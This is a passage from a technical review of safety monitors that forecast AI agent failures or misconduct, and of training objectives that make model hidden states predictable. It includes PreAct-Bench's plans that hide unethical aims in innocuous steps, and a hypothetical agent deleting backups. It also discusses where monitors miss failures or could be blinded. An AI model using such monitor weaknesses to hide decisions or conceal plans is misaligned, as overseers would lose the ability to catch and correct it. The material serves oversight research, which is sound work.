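Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 98 false alarms. If the monitor still warned early on 80% of failures, 62% of alarms would then be right. The loop experiments suggest that it would warn early on fewer, because a stricter threshold also delays alarms on failing runs. When the false-alarm budget was cut from 5% to 1%, the share of all loops with an early warning fell from 66% to 42% on Apertus and from 59% to 18% on Llama. The last two columns of the table apply the same proportional losses to the example.

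| | 5% false alarms | 1%, no early warnings lost | 1%, losses as on Apertus | 1%, losses as on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, out of 200 failures | 160 | 160 | 102 | 48 |
| False alarms | 490 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 62% | 51% | 33% |

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a forecaster that reads only conversation text. A stricter threshold led to fewer false alarms but shorter lead times.

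Whether it is good enough for a quarter of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm ends the run, the monitor stops three healthy runs for each failure it prevents. If an alarm pauses the agent while someone checks the next command, the monitor looks much more useful, because checking the 650 flagged runs finds 160 failures, while checking 650 runs at random would find only about 13.

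### Two monitors built to look ahead

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful dialogue, including answers that sound polite or supportive but drift towards harmful content such as unsafe medical advice. The monitor reads hidden states that the model already computes, so it adds only 2.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate four-billion-parameter model that checks the text as it appears, adds 79%.

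At each token, AERIC combines three linear scores:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t.$$

The researchers trained the hazard score $f_t$ on labels that are positive when a harmful passage starts within a set number of tokens. The support score $c_t$ measures signs that the answer is safe and appropriate, to prevent false alarms on sensitive but helpful answers. The residual score $r_t$ is based on how far the hidden state has moved from a summary of the prompt. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so that it ranks the unsafe one higher. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two scores (here $\beta$ is not a false-alarm budget). AERIC then smooths the combined score over time and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold. The three scores together have just 387 trained parameters.

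The researchers compared AERIC with three guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the AUROC on DiaSafety, a set of ordinary conversations, and Harmful Advice, a set of personal advice.

| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B, hazard score only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
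| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 | 0.371 |

AERIC did slightly better than the best guard model, but the researchers used the monitor's score at the end of each response, so in PREWARN's terms they were testing classification. The hazard score, the part trained on how soon harm will begin, was no better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety and much worse on Harmful Advice. Most of the gain on Harmful Advice came from the support score.

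A second experiment measured how soon AERIC raises an alarm when a model responds to harmful requests. The researchers set its threshold so that at most 10% of safe examples in a separate dataset would trigger it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of prompts for Qwen3-8B and 47% for Gemma, compared with 11% and 33% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But Qwen3Guard-Stream kept its built-in threshold, so the comparison doesn't control for false alarms. The test also didn't mark where harmful content began, and a model may refuse a harmful request, leaving no harm to warn of. For Qwen3-8B, AERIC raised an alarm within the first eight tokens on 57.5% of prompts, so it may mostly be recognising harmful requests.

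Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, adapt a method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. Reachability analysis starts from a set of failure states, such as a collision, and works backwards to find every state that leads there. For a language model, Karnik and Bansal define failure through a function $\ell(z_t)$ of the hidden state $z_t$, whose values they obtain by running a classifier for offensive language on the text so far. The function is positive for inoffensive text and zero or negative for offensive text. They then define the value of a state as the lowest level that $\ell$ will reach between now and the end of the response, at token $T$:

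$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,\,T]} \ell(z_\tau).$$

A state with $V(z_t) \le 0$ leads to offensive text at some point in the response. $V(z_t)$ is a minimum that cannot be computed until the response is finished, so a small neural network estimates it from the current hidden state. One version of the network is trained by passing values back from each state to the one before it, so offensive text late in a response lowers the values of earlier states. A simpler version learns to predict only whether the finished response will be offensive.

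If the value were exact and the model always chose its most probable token, an alarm would mean that offensive text would certainly follow. But the network estimates the value from a single token's state at one layer, which leaves out most of what the model carries forward, and models in use often choose among tokens at random.

On Llama-2-7B, the backward-learning version flagged 98% of the responses that ended up offensive, but also 25% of those that didn't. For the simpler version, the figures were 96% and 16%. Both were far more useful than SAP and RE-Control, two earlier methods from control theory, but these were weak baselines because SAP flagged almost every response and RE-Control almost none. False alarms would still be a serious problem because most responses aren't offensive. On BeaverTails, one of the test sets, 14% of Llama-2-7B's responses were offensive. At that rate, about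 39% of the backward-learning version's alarms would be correct. On UltraSafety, where 4% of responses were offensive, about 14% would be.

The alarms came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. In the timing tests for *AERIC*, Qwen3-8B took about 1.2 seconds to generate 64 tokens. At that speed, 10 tokens take less than a fifth of a second, and even the 137 to 232 tokens in the loop experiments would take about three to four seconds. An automatic rule can act in that time, but a person can't unless the rule first pauses the model.

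Karnik and Bansal's system acts automatically when the estimated value falls to a set threshold or below. It tries small random changes to the hidden state and applies the one that raises the value most. Across five models, this made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive, compared with 12% to 40% for SAP and 17% to 48% for RE-Control. But the steered responses were less closely related to their prompts, and some made little sense. One asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". It still counted as a success because the classifier that defined failure also scored the results.

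### Predicting an unethical act from text

An overseer who can read only an agent's text may also be able to predict misconduct. *PreAct-Bench* (Xu, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 paired plans of five to ten steps each, from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In each pair, one plan does a task honestly, and the other pursues a hidden unethical aim through steps that each look acceptable. For example, somebody revises the scoring criteria for PhD admissions and discusses which applicants suit which professors, in order to favour preselected candidates. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether one will follow.

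The benchmark scores monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unethical plans found. A monitor that calls every plan unethical scores 0.667. The table shows averages over the five domains.

| Monitor | All steps before the act | First 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.907 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.258 |
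| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.796 | 0.266 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.222 | 0.043 |

When given all the steps before the act, several models scored fairly close to humans, while the specialised guard model did badly. Written reasoning didn't help, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell to 0.588 in its reasoning version. When the Qwen models missed an unethical plan, they had often assessed each step in isolation in their written reasoning or treated anything that followed a formal procedure as acceptable.

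When shown only the first 40% of a plan's steps, most monitors missed nearly all the unethical plans. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o caught more of them, so the early steps contain usable clues. Some of these clues may be quirks of the data, since GPT-5-mini also wrote the plans. GPT-4o's F1 score was higher when it saw less text, which suggests that F1 partly reflects how readily a model calls a plan unethical.

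The probe in this comparison reads the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B while that model processes another agent's plan. It is therefore another way of reading the plan's text, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the planning agent's own internal states would reveal more.

Rare failures cause the same difficulty for these monitors as for probes. The researchers calculated results for a setting in which 8% of plans are unethical, a figure they took from the share of malicious requests that users send to chatbots. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but only 35% of its alarms would be right. None of the seven models compared met the researchers' lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of unethical plans while being right in at least 70% of alarms.

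## Which training objectives make internal states predictable?

The monitors discussed so far read internal states that ordinary training happened to produce. Training objectives that reward predictable states use different measures of predictability. Some reward slow change, while others reward regular cycles, small forecasting errors or movement in a straight line. The same signal can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

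A state that never changes is perfectly predictable and would satisfy almost all of these objectives, so developers have to rule it out. Tests of the objectives show whether training makes states predictable, but they provide little evidence on whether an agent's behaviour becomes predictable too, since most used video, financial data or simulated robots.

### Slow features

Slow feature analysis searches a signal for quantities that change as little as possible. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (Creutzig and Sprekeler, 2008) explains that the method is based on the observation that objects rarely change or disappear from one moment to the next. For example, as a robot's camera moves across a kitchen, single pixels change constantly, but the robot stays in the kitchen for minutes.

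Let $x(t)$ be the input at step $t$, which consists of many numbers, and let $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ be the $j$-th feature computed from it. Slow feature analysis chooses the functions $g_j$ to minimise the mean squared change

$$\Delta(y_j) = \big\langle (y_j(t+1) - y_j(t))^2 \big\rangle_t,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over time. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, list three constraints that the features must meet:

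- **Unit variance**, $\langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1$. This prevents the method from making a feature "slow" by shrinking it. Halving a signal cuts its mean squared change to a quarter without making it any easier to predict.
- **Zero mean**, $\langle y_j \rangle = 0$. Without this, a feature that always equals 1 would meet the condition $\langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1$ and never change at all.
- **No correlation**, $\langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0$ for every earlier feature $i$. This stops the second feature from being a copy of the first. It also puts the features in order, from the slowest to the fastest.

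*Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* points out that the method can't produce slow features by smoothing the signal over time, because each feature may depend only on the input at the same step. This matters for oversight because a running average changes slowly but lags behind events.

*A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis* (Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2020) describes the method's two steps. The first step expands the input, typically by adding all the products of pairs of numbers, so that 100 inputs become 5,150. The second finds the weighted sums of these numbers that change most slowly, which takes only standard linear algebra.

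This procedure finds whatever slow features a recording of an agent's hidden states already contains, without changing the agent. To change the states themselves, developers have to make slowness part of the network's training. For example, *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a layered network whose training loss adds the mean squared change of each unit's activity to a penalty for correlation between units.

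### Why slow and predictable are different

For a signal with zero mean and unit variance, the mean squared change depends only on the correlation $C_1$ between each value and the next. Expanding the square gives two averages of $y^2$, each equal to 1, minus twice the average product of neighbouring values:

$$\Delta(y) = 1 + 1 - 2C_1 = 2(1 - C_1).$$

Minimising change is therefore the same as maximising one-step correlation. The table gives the formula's result for four signals, and the share of each signal's variance that the best forecast from past values can explain.

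| Signal | One-step correlation | Mean squared change | Explained one step ahead | Explained ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | 0.9 | 0.2 | 81% | 12% |
| Sine wave with a cycle of about 14 steps | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| White noise (independent random values) | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Alternation between +1 and −1 | −1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

In the random drift, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The best forecast ten steps ahead is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times the present value, which explains $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the variance. The sine wave is exactly as slow, but two past values determine all its future values, because $y_{t+1} = 1.8\,y_t - y_{t-1}$. The alternating signal is perfectly predictable, but slow feature analysis would rank it below pure noise because it has the largest possible mean squared change. An agent that alternates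 between writing a command and reading the result may well have some internal values that alternate in this way.

Slowness can still be a reasonable stand-in for predictability. Weghenkel and Wiskott tested this in 2018 on real-world data, and Windolf and colleagues summarise the outcome: several algorithms that favour predictability extracted features similar to those of slow feature analysis. Windolf and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason. If a signal is Gaussian and reversible, meaning that a recording of it has the same statistics when played backwards, the linear version of slow feature analysis finds the features that carry the most information about the next input. (The one-step correlations must also not be negative, or a signal that keeps flipping its sign would be an exception.)

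An agent's run is usually not reversible. A server can lose its only backup in one step and may never have one again. Slowness doesn't capture this, because playing a recording backwards leaves its mean squared change the same. Seabrook and Wiskott's main result, which compares slow features with the successor representation, illustrates this. The successor representation describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state in the future, with later visits counting for less. When the input names the agent's current state, the two approaches give equivalent features, provided that the representation weights past and future visits equally.

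### Regular cycles

Goerg (2013), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, measures predictability without reference to slowness. Any signal with stable statistics is a mixture of cycles of different frequencies, and its spectral density $f(\lambda)$ gives the share of its variance at each frequency $\lambda$. If a few frequencies account for most of the variance, the signal's past shows how it will continue. White noise has its variance spread evenly over all frequencies. Goerg therefore measures the spread by its entropy and turns it into a score:

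$$\Omega(y) = 1 - \frac{H(y)}{\log 2\pi}, \qquad H(y) = -\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\lambda)\,\log f(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

White noise scores 0. Researchers estimate $\Omega$ from a recording using a finite set of frequencies, which limits the score to between 0 and 1. With 100 frequencies, a signal whose variance is spread evenly over ten of them scores 0.5. Forecastable component analysis searches for the weighted sum of the inputs with the highest score, again with the variance fixed at 1, and then for further sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones.

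A fast cycle scores as high as a slow one, so the alternating signal gets the top score. Goerg found a similar case in the daily returns of eight investment funds between 2002 and 2007. Slow feature analysis and forecastable component analysis gave similar results overall, because daily returns have hardly any correlation beyond a single day. But of the eight features that slow feature analysis produced, the fastest-changing was the second most forecastable.

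The score is easy to compare across models because it needs no forecaster or choice of horizon. However, as Goerg acknowledges, it fully captures how a signal depends on its past only when the signal is Gaussian. For example, the rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$ produces values with a flat spectrum, which score 0, although anyone who knows the rule can compute the next value exactly. Neural networks also apply many nonlinear rules, so a low score for their states wouldn't prove that the states are unpredictable.

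### Small uncertainty given the past

Other methods measure forecasting error directly. Predictable feature analysis looks for features that a linear forecaster can predict from their own last $p$ values with the smallest squared error. This is hard to optimise because the best forecaster depends on the features and vice versa. The method therefore starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster uses past values of the whole input.

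Weghenkel, Fischer and Wiskott (2016), in *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis*, drop the assumption that the forecaster is linear. They minimise the average variance that remains in the next value once the past is known:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+1} \mid y_t, \dots, y_{t-p+1})\big],$$

summed over all features. To estimate it, their method takes each moment in a recording, finds the moments with the most similar recent past, and checks how far apart the values that followed are. If the next values are close together whenever the pasts are similar, the feature is predictable.

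One comparison of the methods used artificial data with ten inputs. The first was random noise $\xi_t$, the second was the same noise delayed by one step, $\xi_{t-1}$, and the other eight were unrelated noise. Half of the combined variance of the first two inputs can be predicted from their current values, because the current value of the first is the next value of the second. Forecastable component analysis and the graph-based method found this pair, but slow feature analysis and predictable feature analysis didn't.

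The formula for mean squared change explains why slow feature analysis failed. The sum of the two inputs, rescaled to unit variance, has a one-step correlation of 0.5 and a mean squared change of 1, so the method finds it. Their difference, rescaled the same way, has a correlation of −0.5 and a mean squared change of 3, so the method ranks it below noise, which has a mean squared change of 2. Predictable feature analysis probably failed because the delayed input is perfectly predictable from the whole input but is only noise by itself. An overseer's forecaster could fail in the same way if it receives only part of the state that made a feature predictable in training.

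Weghenkel and colleagues relate their measure to predictive information, the amount of information that the past holds about the next value:

$$I = H(y_{t+1}) - H(y_{t+1} \mid \text{past}).$$

The entropy $H(y_{t+1})$ is the uncertainty about the next value without knowing the past, and $H(y_{t+1} \mid \text{past})$ is the uncertainty that remains once the past is known. Predictive information is the difference between them. A constant feature has none, because both entropies are zero, so a useful feature must vary a lot and still be predictable. Objectives that reward only small forecasting errors lower the remaining uncertainty but do nothing to keep the initial uncertainty from falling too. Fixing the variance at 1 helps prevent that fall, and the techniques developers use to train neural networks do so in various ways.

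### Two meanings of predictive coding

Researchers use the term "predictive coding" for two different ideas. One is Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, in which each layer of a network predicts the current activity of the layer below. The lower layer passes up only the prediction error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed, and the higher layer adjusts its own activity until the error is small. A small error means that the higher layer accounts well for what the lower layer is doing now, not that anyone can foresee what either layer will do next.

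The other idea is to learn features that help to predict later features. Creutzig and Sprekeler use the term in roughly this sense, for a system that encodes the information in its input that bears on future inputs. The best-known training method of this kind is contrastive predictive coding, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. The network summarises a sequence up to step $t$ and has to pick out the true state at step $t+k$ from $N$ candidates, of which the others come from elsewhere in the data. It gives each candidate $j$ a score $s_j$ for how well it matches the prediction, and the loss is

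$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{true}}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

The loss itself discourages constant states. If all states were the same, every candidate would have the same score and the loss would be $\log N$, which is no better than guessing.

The choice of wrong candidates decides what the network has to learn. Suppose developers train the disk-cleaning agent with wrong candidates taken from runs on other companies' servers. The network could then find the true state just by recognising the server, much as the probes scored well by recognising hard tasks, and its states would need to contain nothing about what the agent will do there. Taking wrong candidates from the same run prevents this, but *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem it can cause. An agent that wanders may take a long time to get from one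 state to another that is only a few steps away, and the training then pushes the two apart.

### World models that predict their own states

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Some world models predict the next camera image, including unneeded details such as the texture of a table. Others predict only the next internal state. The best-known of these are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

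*LeWorldModel* is a small recent example, with 15 million parameters. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. It has two parts, which learn together. An encoder turns each image $o_t$ into a state $z_t$ of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next state from recent states and actions. In its simplest form, with a single past state,

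$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Training can lower this loss by improving the predictor or by changing the encoder so that its states are easier to predict. Because the loss also trains the encoder, the method can produce predictable states as well as forecast existing ones.

The predictor takes an action as input and forecasts what would follow, so its training does not influence which action an agent chooses. However, agents that plan with such a model are easier to oversee in one respect, because they produce an explicit plan. LeWorldModel's planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and keeps those whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. An overseer could read the resulting plan the way Chung and colleagues read MuZero's. But the planner carries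 out only the first part of its plan before planning again, and its forecasts get worse further ahead because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

Maes and colleagues also used the prediction error to measure surprise. When they made objects jump to random positions mid-run, the error rose sharply in all three environments they tested. When they changed an object's colour, the error rose less, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. An overseer could treat such a rise as an alarm, but it comes only after the unexpected event.

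### Collapse and how to prevent it

If training uses only the prediction loss, the encoder can give the same state for every image and the predictor can output that state every time, which reduces the loss to zero. This is called collapse, and it is the neural-network version of the constant feature in slow feature analysis. The loss can also be misleading when collapse is only partial. If the encoder makes all its states ten times smaller, the squared error falls by a factor of 100, even though the states are no more predictable.

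Some developers avoid collapse by keeping a pretrained image encoder fixed and training only the predictor. This works for planning, but it can't make the encoder's states more predictable. Others train the states to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, which risks filling them with visual detail irrelevant to the task. Where neither option is suitable, developers mostly use the contrastive method or one of three others.

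**Variance constraints** are the closest to slow feature analysis. VICReg adds one penalty when any number in the state varies too little across a batch of examples, and another when two numbers are correlated. These penalties replace slow feature analysis's strict conditions of unit variance and no correlation, which are hard to impose on a large network. Developers have to balance the penalties against the prediction loss. PLDM, an earlier world model based on VICReg, has seven terms in its training objective and six settings to tune.

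**Stop-gradient** changes how the network learns from an error. Suppose the predictor outputs 2 for some number in the state, and its actual next value is 3. Ordinary training reduces the error from both sides, by raising the prediction and by adjusting the encoder so that the actual value comes out lower. With a stop-gradient, written sg, training treats the actual value as fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

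A stop-gradient prevents training from directly pulling the target towards the prediction. Many systems also compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Wang and colleagues found the stop-gradient effective in their experiments, but note that collapse remains possible in theory. According to Maes and colleagues, training with these techniques doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to guarantee what the states will be like.

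**SIGReg**, the device in LeWorldModel, controls the overall distribution of the states. It pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions would be difficult, so SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions $u^{(m)}$ and projects all the states $Z$ in a batch onto each of them. Each projection gives a list of single numbers, and a standard statistical test $T$ measures how far the list is from a bell curve. The penalty is the average over the $M$ directions, and a weight $\lambda$ sets its strength:

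$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(Z u^{(m)}\big).$$

The method relies on a theorem by Cramér and Wold, which implies that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches too. Collapsed states fail the test in all directions, since every list would contain a single repeated number. Only $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. Maes and colleagues used 0.1, and values from 0.01 to 0.2 also worked well on the block-pushing task. At 0.5, the penalty outweighed the prediction loss and the model learned the dynamics badly.

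None of these methods controls which information the states keep. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a linear probe estimated the cube's position from LeWorldModel's states with a correlation of 0.997 between estimated and true values. For the speed of the arm's joints, the correlation was only 0.095, compared with 0.763 for states from DINOv2, a fixed encoder. Part of this difference may come from DINOv2's far larger training set. Still, states can vary a lot, follow a bell curve and be easy to predict without containing a quantity that an overseer wants to monitor.

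### Straight paths

A state can also be easy to predict because it keeps moving in the same direction. Wang and colleagues turn this into a training objective called temporal straightening. They take three successive states and compute the two changes between them, $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$. The straightness $C$ is the cosine of the angle between the changes, and the loss falls as it rises:

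$$C = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda(1 - C).$$

The straightening term $1 - C$ is 0 if the path continues straight ahead, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it doubles back.

Straightness is closely related to slowness. If the two changes have the same length, the squared difference between them, divided by their squared length, is $2(1-C)$. This is the formula for mean squared change with $C$ in place of the one-step correlation, so straightening in effect rewards slow changes in direction. A state that moves fast but steadily does well on straightness and badly on slowness. The alternating signal does as badly as possible on both, because it reverses direction at every step. $C$ ignores the length of the changes, so a forecaster can't tell how far the state will move next just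 from knowing that its path is perfectly straight.

In the mazes that Wang and colleagues tested, straightening made planning more successful, and the distance between two straightened states closely matched the smallest number of moves between them. An overseer could in principle use such distances to estimate how many steps separate an agent from a dangerous state, which would set a limit on the lead time. But the distance is the same in both directions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unsuitable where actions can't be undone. For example, an agent might delete a backup in one step and have no way to restore it.

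Straightening may also be a poor fit for agents whose actions change abruptly. The mathematical analysis of straightening assumes a linear world model, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$, and defines the model as straight if $A$ is close to the identity matrix. The next state is then roughly $z_t + Ba_t$, so each change in the state depends almost entirely on the action, and the path is straight only if successive actions are similar. That is plausible for a robot arm, which moves smoothly. But an agent that issues commands can go from listing folders to deleting one in a single step, and a penalty on sharp turns would tend to make that switch less visible in its state. Nobody appears to have tested whether straightening hides such decisions from a monitor.

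Straight paths can also emerge without a straightening loss. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's paths became steadily straighter as it learned the block-pushing task. They ended up straighter than those of PLDM, which has a loss term for smooth change over time. Maes and colleagues suggest this is partly because SIGReg controls how states are distributed at each time step but not how they follow one another, so the encoder can learn simple paths.

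Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own world models and attributed it to the prediction loss, since states that change direction abruptly are harder to predict. But when they trained one type of encoder from scratch without the straightening loss, its paths were extremely curved in three of the four environments. They also cite studies that observed straightening in language models trained only to predict the next word, so those models may already have some of what a straightening loss aims for.

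## How are language models trained to predict their own hidden states?

Developers make a language model's hidden states more predictable by adding a second loss to next-token training. One method trains a small network to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The other methods penalise the model when its successive states deviate from a straight line, so that an overseer could extrapolate later states from past ones. The small network predicts states well when it is given the tokens that follow, but without them its predictions have stayed usable for only about five tokens on ordinary prose. Straight-line methods have predicted states up to three reasoning steps ahead, though it is unclear how much overseers can learn about the reasoning from those states.

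### What ordinary training already does

As a language model processes text, its hidden states at each layer form a path with one point per token. The path's curvature measures how sharply it bends, and is the angle whose cosine is the straightness $C$ used in temporal straightening. For unrelated random points, this angle would average about 120°, because a step away from the average state is usually followed by a step back towards it.

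Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured the curvature of hidden-state paths in Gemma-2-27B on 600 story passages. The paths became straighter from the first layer to the middle ones, then bent more again towards the output. Shuffling the words of each passage weakened the effect, so it depends on the text as well as the network's design. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that near the output, the direction of one change barely helps predict the direction of the next, which leaves little to extrapolate from.

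Curvature is also related to how certain a model is about the next token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) averaged the curvature over the last few tokens and compared it with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, entropy tended to be higher after sharper bends. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, in the middle layers, so curvature explains only about 2% of the variation in entropy, which is far too little for a monitor. The correlation was weak at the start of Pythia's training and strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through, as the paths began to straighten.

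To test whether curvature affects uncertainty, King and colleagues nudged single hidden states. Nudges in the plane of the two latest changes in hidden state raised or lowered curvature and entropy together, while nudges in random directions had no reliable effect. They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. On all three test sets, these models were slightly more certain of the next token than models trained without the penalty, which made their outputs a little more predictable.

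Straightening varies across the parts of a task. In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma random walks on a grid with a word at each point. As the walks grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model got better at predicting which words could come next, and its paths became straighter. In a second experiment, the model saw several questions with their answers before a new question. Its paths straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer. They stayed about as curved as before over the answers when the task was naming capitals, and became more curved there when it was solving riddles. If agents follow the same pattern, their states will be easier to extrapolate in the routine text around a command than in the command itself.

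### Next-latent prediction

Ordinary training does little to make a language model gather everything important in its latest state, because a mechanism called attention lets the model look up information from all earlier tokens. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's instructions forbid touching the backup folder. Forty steps later, the agent may still be able to look up that rule, but a forecaster that sees only the agent's latest state may find no trace of it.

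Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, address this with a method called next-latent prediction, or NextLat. They train the language model together with a latent dynamics model, a small network that receives the final-layer state $h_t$ and the next token $X_{t+1}$. It predicts the next state as a change to the present one:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, X_{t+1}).$$

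The dynamics model doesn't have access to earlier tokens, although the actual next state may depend on all of them. Its prediction can be accurate only if $h_t$ contains the information from those tokens that affects the next state.

Training minimises three losses together:

- **The next-token loss**, $-\log p(X_{t+1} \mid h_t)$, is the ordinary one. It is small when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.
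- **The state loss** compares predicted states with actual ones. For predictions more than one step ahead, the dynamics model receives its own previous prediction as input, along with the actual next token, and continues for $d$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{h} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}(h_{t+i}),\, \hat h_{t+i}\big).$$

- **The KL loss** compares the token probabilities that follow from the two states. The model's output layer $p$ converts both states into probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart these are:

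$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \mathrm{sg}(h_{t+i})) \,\big\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big).$$

Smooth L1 is a measure of error that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few large errors don't dominate training. The KL loss is useful because two states can be numerically close and still differ in the few directions that determine the next token. Training keeps the output layer fixed for this loss, so the network can reduce it only by improving the predicted states. The full objective is

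$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}} + \lambda_h \mathcal{L}_h + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the two weights were between 0.1 and 2 in most experiments.

With the stop-gradient (sg) in place, training can still reduce the state loss by improving the dynamics model or by putting more useful information into $h_t$. In a test on short stories, Teoh and colleagues found that removing the stop-gradient from the state loss made the hidden states slightly easier to predict, but probes predicted later tokens from those states less accurately.

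Forecasting error can also mislead developers during training. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the state loss rose near the end of training even though the dynamics model's token forecasts kept improving. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the scale or arrangement of the states may have changed, which would affect the loss without making the forecasts worse.

The language model doesn't need the dynamics model after training. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which reuses NextLat, discards the dynamics model at that point. An overseer would want to keep it, since it is already trained to predict the language model's hidden states. The dynamics model for the 1.3-billion-parameter language model had only about 80 million parameters.

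### Belief states

NextLat aims to make each hidden state a belief state, a summary of the past that contains everything in it that helps to predict the future. More exactly, let $X_{1:t}$ be the text so far and $X_{t+1:T}$ the rest. A summary $b_t$ of the text so far is a belief state if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}\big]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the remaining tokens. For example, let $f$ be 1 if the remaining text contains a command to delete the backup, and 0 otherwise. Both sides are then the probability of such a command, and the equation requires $b_t$ to give the same probability as the whole text so far. Because this must hold for every $f$, someone who knows $b_t$ can't improve any forecast of the text by reading what came before.

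Ordinary training already produces something like a belief state in simple cases. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) considers text that depends on a hidden variable, much as an agent's commands might depend on whether it is on a test server or the company's live one. The belief state is the probability of each value of that variable, given the tokens so far. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable. A linear map from the model's states recovered a noisier version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would compute.

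Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee belief states, however. Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state if two conditions hold at every position:

$$p(X_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}),$$

$$p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, X_{t+1}) = P(h_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t+1}).$$

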